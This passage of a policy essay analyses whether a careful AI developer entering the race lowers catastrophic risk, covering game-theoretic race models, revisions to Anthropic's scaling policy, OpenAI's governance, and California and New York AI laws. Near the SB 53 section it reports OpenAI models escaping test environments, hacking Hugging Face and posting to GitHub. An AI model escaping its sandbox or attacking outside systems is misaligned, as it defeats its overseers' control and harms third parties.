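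*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two well-informed rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They push it further if each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also lead companies to hold back too long, because each would rather let a rival experiment first and learn from the results. An entrant that ran those experiments and shared what it found would be useful to everyone. Anthropic said it would do something close to this.

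### Will rivals slow down too?

Believers in a race to the top think *a* is substantial, and the formal work gives them some support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. All the companies can end up better off. A public project designed to put safety first can have a similar effect.

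A private entrant may find it difficult to commit to staying slow. Unlike a government project, it needs customers to pay for its compute contracts, so its rivals have good reason to doubt that it would keep the commitment if it began to fall behind.

Gan estimates that when one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule that held all three to the same low level would lower the chance to 6 percent. One company's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would.

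In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up rather than slow down too. They speed up if the prize is small compared with the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. With three companies, this happens when the prize is less than three times that value.

On 24 February Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It had earlier promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version drops that approach because, it argues, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". In the formula, a careful company that stops has no chance of winning, so the risk returns to *r*. This holds if its rivals ignore the pause, but in Gan's main scenario the pause still removes 18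 points of risk.

Imitation can also make other developers less careful, which would make *a* negative. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in 2023, so others watch what it does with the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped that other companies would copy the risk reports in the new version, but worried that some would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

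### Can the entrant stay careful and still win?

Critics of the companies often accept that a founder starts out careful but expect competition to push *c* up towards *r*. An entrant usually starts behind, which may make this more likely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Their choices depended on their own earlier moves, their opponent's moves and whether they were falling behind. Their general appetite for risk did not by itself explain the unsafe choices. A short game is weak evidence about a company with a board and safety staff, but it suggests that cautious people can behave recklessly when they are losing.

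The entrant also can't choose *c* and *w* separately. Extra care usually takes time, so a company that lowers *c* tends to lower *w* as well. It can recover its chance of winning by raising more money and hiring more researchers, but its rivals will respond, and *s* will go up.

A founder could avoid some of this by planning to stay slightly behind the leaders. If the company has only a 5 percent chance of winning but still cuts its rivals' risk by 2 points, its benefit is 2.4 points instead of 4.4. It would still do more good than a company at the front if it added over 2 points less to the risk from racing. But most of its benefit would come from influence, so it would need good evidence that companies copy a competitor that isn't beating them.

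The effect also depends on which developers the entrant displaces. If it mostly takes staff and customers from the second most careful developer, the relevant *r* may be 12 percent instead of 20, and the entrant's care lowers the risk by only 0.6 points. Anthropic's founders might have had some influence at OpenAI if they had stayed. If their departure made OpenAI less careful, the calculation should include the added risk.

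Deciding whether an existing company should quit is different from deciding whether to found one. Quitting would end the pressure the company puts on its rivals, but it could not undo the research it has published or the investment it has drawn into the field. Someone can therefore think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake.

### Several founders with the same idea

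The formula treats the entrant as the only person considering entry. In practice, several founders have made the same argument, each believing they would be more careful than the others. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples and models how such beliefs affect a race.

In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying AGI, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. If they are equally careful, a player who waits is no safer, because the other will deploy anyway. Since each player faces the same danger whether it deploys or waits, even an enormous danger doesn't deter either from deploying.

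If a player thinks its rival is less careful, the risk of a catastrophe gives the player an extra incentive to deploy first. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of avoiding one. Suppose deployment costs 100 and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. A founder thinks their own company has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the rival has an 80 percent chance. The premium is 100, which covers the cost of deployment, so the founder would deploy first even if the system had no commercial value. If both companies had a 90 percent chance, the system would have to be worth at least 111.

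The premium grows with a founder's fear of catastrophe, so the most worried people have the strongest reason to race. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning people can each take an action alone and the one who most overrates it goes ahead. Similarly, founders who overestimate their own care are more likely to start companies, so anyone who finds that the formula favours entry should probably raise their estimate of *c*.

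Several founders can together raise the risk even when each one's calculation looks sound. Suppose a careful winner would lower the risk by 10 points, and three founders each expect a 30 percent chance of winning and 2 points of added risk from racing. Each then predicts that entering will lower the risk by 1 point. If all three enter, each has only a 20 percent chance of winning, and together they add 6 points. If all three are as careful as they believe, the expected benefit is also 6 points and the risk is unchanged. If only one is, the expected benefit is 2 points and the risk rises by 4.

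Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival deploys immediately if the founder waits, which is a strong form of the replacement argument. The premium would shrink if waiting gave the rival time to improve its safety or gave a government time to act.

Fudenberg and Koh get nearly the opposite result about danger in their model of two companies that can pause. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are possible, and when it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer stable. Each company knows that a disaster would end its own profits, and it can pause now and resume later. They add that restraint becomes easier if companies care about public harm as well as profits. Careful leadership could therefore help sustain restraint, but this supports making existing companies more careful more than it supports founding another.

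### Does safety research slow only the careful?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that even safety research can backfire. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
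3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers propose.

If all four are true, each new safety measure slows the careful companies while the others pull ahead, and the leaders' better models then help them extend their lead. The post therefore ranks strong safety research with weak policy below weak research with weak policy. The best case is strong research with laws that make everyone use it.

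With the earlier numbers, and leaving out *s* and *a*, the formula gives a total risk of 17 percent. Suppose a new safety technique lowers the careful company's risk from 10 to 8 percent but also slows the company down. If the company's chance of winning falls from 30 to 25 percent, the total risk is still 17 percent. If it falls below 25 percent, the technique increases the total risk.

The argument is coherent, but small changes to its assumptions can reverse its conclusion. If rivals adopt enough of the technique to lower their own risk from 20 to 19 percent, the careful company's chance of winning can fall to about 18 percent before the technique does net harm. The post acknowledges that even the worst companies might adopt some of the research, that customers and investors might prefer safer companies, and that premise 2 may be the weakest.

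Whether one more careful developer lowers the risk depends largely on the kind of research it does. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work, and the large developers all adopted it because it improved their products. Research like this spreads without a law, though it may also speed up the race between developers. The argument for a law is most convincing for measures that only delay a developer, such as a month of extra testing before it uses a new model internally.

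Gan finds a related but milder effect when all companies improve together. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the companies race faster in response, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

Larger safety budgets have a similar weakness. If all three companies raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute for both from customers, and the risk falls to 54 percent. With the same safety budget and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be about 4 percent. On these figures, safety research helps even without a law, but it helps far more with one. This supports spending more on advocacy,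 but not by cutting safety research unless that research mostly produces slow and optional checks.

### Entry compared with advocacy

The formula treats politics crudely, counting better policy only as a cut in rivals' risk. A law that made every developer safer would also lower *c*, so if the 2-point cut in the earlier example came from such a law, it would be worth the full 2 points instead of 1.4. But a new company is also another large business with an interest in weak rules, and if its lobbying delays a good law, the risk from every developer stays higher for longer.

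The formula also compares entry with doing nothing, though the founders could have done something else. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a law that cuts every developer's risk from 20 to 10 percent, for an expected reduction of 1 point. Entry also gives a net reduction of 1 point if it has no effect on rivals and adds 2 points of racing risk, but it takes billions of dollars and could turn out to do harm. If the campaign has only a 1 percent chance of success, entry's expected benefit is ten times the campaign's.

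Most of the billions invested in a careful developer were never available for political campaigning, because investors put them in to earn a return. But the founders could have used their own time, their reputations and the early money from people who shared their fears for advocacy instead.

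## Do careful developers stay careful as they grow?

A careful founder lowers the risk only if the company is still careful when it builds very powerful AI. That may be ten years and several hundred billion dollars after the founding. Many critics think growth makes companies less careful. They point mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both gone back on what people understood to be promises.

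### How growth could change a company

The need for funding can make a developer less careful even if nobody there becomes greedy. Frontier training needs more compute every year, and few developers can pay for it out of their own profits. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that "increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results", in an email that OpenAI later published. A developer in this position has to keep returning to investors with something better than last time. Even investors without votes can influence it, because they can stay out of the next funding round. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in 2025, Amodei wrote that taking money from Gulf states would give them "some soft power" through the implied promise of later investment, though he thought Anthropic could take the money and still resist that influence.

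Suppliers also have leverage over developers, because most developers rent chips from a handful of cloud companies and nobody else could replace that many chips at short notice. Employees have leverage too, since many own shares that would lose value in a long pause, and a rival would hire most of them within weeks. The people who worry most about a company's direction also tend to resign, as Anthropic's founders did from OpenAI, so those who remain are more comfortable with that direction.

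The hardest pressure to resist comes from the mission. A company that exists to influence the frontier loses its influence if it falls behind, so even managers who care only about safety have a reason to keep up. Suppose a place at the frontier is worth 100 units of safety, and each year the company must either lose that place or drop a precaution worth 20. Dropping the precaution looks right each year because it gives up 20 units to keep 100, but after six years the company has given up 120.

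Growth can also help a developer stay careful. A rich company can pay for a large safety team and survive a delayed product, and it has a reputation to lose.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so its board didn't answer to anyone with a financial stake in it. But OpenAI didn't have enough money to carry out its plans.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The board still had a duty to the mission and kept its legal powers, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. However, OpenAI now had investors, employees with a share in the profits and one dominant supplier of compute, all of whom stood to lose if the board used those powers against the business.

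On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, which had by then promised OpenAI about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

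The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. A better-prepared board might have done better. This one explained its decision so badly that even employees with no shares could reasonably refuse to follow it. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown of trust, not a disagreement about safety. The crisis therefore strongly suggests that a board can do little without its staff, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI had already become careless.

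OpenAI's broken promise about compute suggests that developers can become less careful as they grow. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team to study how to control AI much smarter than people. Ten months later the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

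In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled the business would own shares but lose control. Investors were pressing for a change, and SoftBank later promised new money but would cut the amount by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

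Under the structure OpenAI completed that October, the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors and owns about 26 percent of the shares. One of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The cap on profits is gone. The nonprofit probably kept control because public officials had legal authority over it as a charity, which they don't have over an ordinary start-up. But the 2023 board also had the power to appoint and remove, and the current board would face the same staff and suppliers if it used that power.

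A single wealthy owner frees an AI developer from having to court outside investors, but it can also overrule the founders directly. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders' safeguards had little success. The ethics board they asked for when they sold the company never became a visible check on Google. They spent years seeking more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

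### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar understanding, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. Some Anthropic employees later said that this had been a rough strategy at the time and never a commitment.

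Anthropic's own documents don't fully support either account. In a 2023 statement, the company explained why it had held Claude back but did not promise to release only second-best models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed rival models on most standard tests, and did not announce a change of policy.

Two people with the same impression are unlikely to have both misheard, so Amodei probably described something like this policy, though that doesn't make it a promise with terms anyone could check. But Anthropic benefited from the belief that it had such a policy while it was raising money from people who feared a race, and it owed them an explanation when it departed from that policy.

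### The scaling policy

Written commitments are easier to compare. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used "if-then" rules. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place, or wait until they were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

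The pledge always had an exception. GovAI says it originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic would have argued to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its revisions, which did not all go in one direction. The table lists the main changes and omits version 3.3, which mostly redefined one weapons threshold.

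| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for competitors | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, beyond passing preset tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
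| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied duty to pause; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models; public safety goals |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The company's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a report |

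Most of the rules Anthropic has tightened concern what it tells people, while the most important ones it has loosened concern what it must do to its models or stop doing. Publishing a report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, whereas waiting for security that could stop a foreign intelligence service might take a year. We would expect much the same revisions if commercial pressure were shaping the policy.

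Version 2.2 is also awkward because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply the standard to a model. Anthropic explained that attackers were more likely to misuse a model through its public product than to steal it, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. That may be right, but Anthropic could have given the same explanation a year earlier.

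The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. If Anthropic is about to build such a system and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a system has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. Neither rule applies in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and added in April that it remains free to do so, as any company is.

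### Who could stop Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI closely and designed a different structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and that share does not shrink when the company sells more stock.

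Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in proportion to the public's. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining, whereas the Trust's share never expires. In October 2026 the Trust had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz judged that the Trust still looked like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

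Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports Lichtenberg's figures, which put each founder's stake at about 1.4 percent of the company, or about $14 billion if Anthropic is worth $1 trillion. Each would keep nearly $3 billion. The pledge makes greed a less likely explanation for their choices, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to stay at the frontier for the sake of the mission.

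The Trust acts mainly by choosing directors, and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and another officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees therefore can't veto a weaker version, though they could elect directors who would reject it. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware company for neglecting its public benefit, so most of the people at risk have no claim.

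This structure protects Anthropic well against a revolt by shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders. But OpenAI's investors had no votes either, and in 2023 its chief executive, staff and a supplier defeated the board. Anthropic's structure offers less protection against those groups. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, an alliance like the one that restored Altman by threatening to leave would have a formal way to win at Anthropic.

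Overruling the Trust might be a good thing if the trustees misjudged the danger and the staff saw it clearly. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they were worried about AI. But the Trust exists for cases in which the people inside the company are wrong, which is when the founders and staff would most want to overrule it.

### AI that builds AI

Anthropic's plans for automated research are the clearest example of the gap between its warnings and its business. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) collects the evidence. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI that builds better AI, which then does the same. Anthropic warned in 2023 that using AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive faster, but that same year it was reportedly offering investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".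 In September 2026 Amodei wrote that self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all". By October Claude was writing more than 90 percent of its own code, according to the share-sale filing.

The institute campaigns against this kind of research and published its list two days before Anthropic announced that the share sale had closed, so it had no reason to include anything favourable. But the gap is real. Mowshowitz, who is friendlier to Anthropic, also thought self-improvement was the company's core business plan, and noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

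The company's later amendments to the filing were more open about the danger. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic told investors it had previously failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research until after they happened. It also said that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, and that it was considering a policy change to guarantee this. A week later it decided that it had met the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which was based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, had itself crossed the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

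Anthropic had redefined this threshold three times between February and July 2026. The July version excluded cases in which AI merely kept progress from slowing down. Four months later, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, on the basis of models that did not exist yet. That announcement is some evidence against the suspicion that the company was changing the definition so that it would never have to cross the threshold.

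GovAI offers a possible reason for both. Under the old policy, a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make one. Since February, a declaration has mainly required progress on security and monitoring, and more reporting. It may also impress investors. The weaker consequences seem to have made the company more candid, as its defenders predicted, but they also let it announce the danger and carry on.

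### What has restraint cost?

The companies answer the charge of drift partly by pointing to things they gave up. The costs vary a great deal.

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. It had no product to sell, so waiting did it little harm beyond mockery from other researchers. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. This delayed some revenue, but no rival had released anything as good, so OpenAI kept its lead.

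Google probably lost more by being cautious. It demonstrated a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly out of concern for its accuracy and for Google's reputation. Holding back lost Google the lead in chatbots to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. Once that loss was obvious, Google abandoned its caution and rushed out a competitor within about four months of ChatGPT's release.

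Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 may have been its most expensive, since the company could perhaps have launched a popular chatbot before ChatGPT, though no one can know whether customers would have come. When Anthropic held back the Mythos models in 2026, Amodei measured the loss in months of lead, not dollars. The company still made its $974 million operating profit in the second quarter, even though most of the quarter passed before the models' general release. Anthropic also refused to drop its limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon, at some risk to its government business.

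Other safeguards were cheaper. Anthropic wrote in February that it had introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, on its own and "at reasonable costs". It also tends to meet the smaller goals it sets itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards in October, almost three months before the deadline. The system was meant to match the hundreds of outsiders who look for such weaknesses in return for rewards. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this goal.

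The latest case is too recent to judge. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also announced a delay in training that day. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the delay counts against the more cynical forecasts.

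None of these choices forced a company to give up a funding round or leave the frontier permanently. The companies have made sacrifices they could absorb, and have revised several promises that might have required much larger ones. The theory of commercial pressure predicts this behavior, but managers who sincerely believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good would behave the same way.

### Drift or a change of mind?

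Anthropic replies that it always meant the scaling policy to be a living document. That is true, but it would excuse any revision, so the company's more specific reasons deserve more attention. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its longer explanation, Anthropic added that tests often can't show whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and that a single company may be unable to meet the highest security standards. RAND, a research institute, calls the top standard "currently not possible" in a report and expects that reaching it will take help from the national security community.

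Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they hardly support a weaker duty to wait, since uncertainty about a danger usually calls for more caution. The second technical reason, that the required safeguards may be impossible to build, has a similar problem. The 2023 policy already committed Anthropic to pause if it could not build them, so that possibility is a poor reason to weaken the pledge.

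The argument from competition is stronger, because a pause by one company might leave frontier development to careless ones. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and its policy already included an exception for it. Anthropic also conceded in the 2026 policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before having to sacrifice anything to keep it.

This can still be a justified change of mind. GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the new version, mainly because they thought its risk reports and public safety goals helped make up for the lost pledge. On balance, they also preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep in practice. But they thought Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation if it believed only collective action would work. Mowshowitz, however, reports in *Anthropic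 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and now expect it to make only efforts that don't interfere much with its business plans.

Apparent hypocrisy is a poor guide to whether a developer has stayed careful. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in June in which both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. A company that had stopped caring about the risks might behave this way, but so might one that wanted a rule for everyone and saw no point in stopping alone.

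Changes that hurt the company would be better evidence. If Anthropic were revising its policies in response to what it learned, some of those lessons should have led it to accept expensive new limits. The outside reviews of April 2026 are a small example at best. The pause in releases is a better one, if it lasts after a rival releases a stronger model. It would also help if companies said in advance what would make them drop a commitment, and let someone without shares decide whether it had happened. OpenAI did neither before it proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and it retreated only after officials became involved, so the case for drift is stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

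If competition from careless rivals is the only obstacle, we would expect Anthropic to restore the duty to pause once a law binds those rivals or once it has a clear lead. Its policy commits it to much of this, but lets it decide whether the evidence of a lead is clear. If Anthropic reached automated research six months ahead of everyone else, its managers would have to conclude that they had a clear lead in order to restore the duty, when employees, shareholders and cloud suppliers would all prefer to hear that a competitor was close behind.

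## What has political work achieved?

A law can take decisions like this away from a company's managers. A regulator with the power to block a model would judge the danger itself and apply the same rule to rivals that never wrote a safety policy. This is the main argument for putting politics first, since voluntary rules bind only the developers that adopt them, and the least careful developers rarely do. In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

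A common rule also makes caution cheaper. An extra month of testing can cost a company customers if its rivals skip it, but much less if everyone has to wait. Laws tend to last, too. Congress rarely repeals one outright, so a law that passes now might still apply when much stronger systems exist. (A bad law would be just as hard to get rid of.)

Political work can also achieve a lot with few resources. Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit, co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act, two of the first American laws on frontier AI safety. Few state legislators have staff who understand frontier models, so anyone who brings them a workable draft can influence the text of a bill. A group that small could do very little to change how Google trains its models.

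### Why politics might fail

Legislatures are slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) pointed out that Congress also let social media companies regulate themselves, and still does.

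A hostile government can block a law or undo an order. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. If he vetoes a bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

Voters may also want regulation without caring about it enough to change their vote. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Such broad agreement is rare in American politics, but people can tell a pollster they favour guardrails without giving anything up, and a politician who ignores the issue may lose very few votes.

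Finally, the danger that companies will move abroad is smaller than it sounds, because laws of this kind generally apply to anyone who sells in the territory. A developer that moved its offices out of California would still have to obey Californian law or give up its Californian customers. Amodei has dismissed companies' threats to leave as a bargaining tactic.

A better version of the objection is that companies might build their next data centres in countries with weaker rules, and foreign developers might gain on American ones. No one would relocate a data centre to avoid publishing a safety plan, but they could do so to avoid a cap on training. The objection therefore gets stronger as laws get stricter. This is a problem for advocates, because the strictest laws might do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

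### The pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training stronger systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause in response and no government imposed one.

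The letter probably helped bring AI safety to politicians' attention. By November 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already alarming people, so there is no good way to tell how much the letter added.

Biden's executive order on AI shows how short-lived an executive order can be. It took a few months to write, whereas a law might have taken years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

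The demand for a pause has since gained more powerful supporters. Newsweek reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. These measures are still far from having a majority in Congress.

### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

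The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, over opposition from several large developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the next bill, SB 53, he agreed that California needed safety protocols but said he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. An early version of SB 53 passed the state senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025.

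SB 53 requires much less. It has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings describes as risks of more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

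California's SB 53 turned voluntary safety promises into legal duties, which matters most for companies that treated their promises lightly. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that Elon Musk's xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its published safety policy.

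The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

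The dispute points to a weakness in SB 53's design. A company that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vaguer plan or promise less. The law also lets developers revise their plans if they publish and explain the change, so it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its implied duty to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The fines are also small, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and at its third-quarter pace Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes.

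A worse gap appeared in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. SB 53 requires companies to report death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Hugging Face attack fitted none of these categories, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway, a day after disclosing that another unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED.

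In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. It had opposed the law a year earlier, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. The existing law gave the company something specific to propose amending, which is an advantage of passing a weak law first. But SB 53 has mostly changed what companies publish rather than how they build or test models, and the largest developers were already publishing safety plans of some kind.

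### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases, and it creates an office to oversee developers. It comes into force on 1 January 2027, so its effect on developers is still unknown.

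The Illinois legislature next passed SB 315, another safety bill for frontier models, in the weeks before Congress got its first large bipartisan draft in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 is also too recent to have a track record. But each new state law gives companies another set of requirements to reconcile, and so another reason to want a single federal law.

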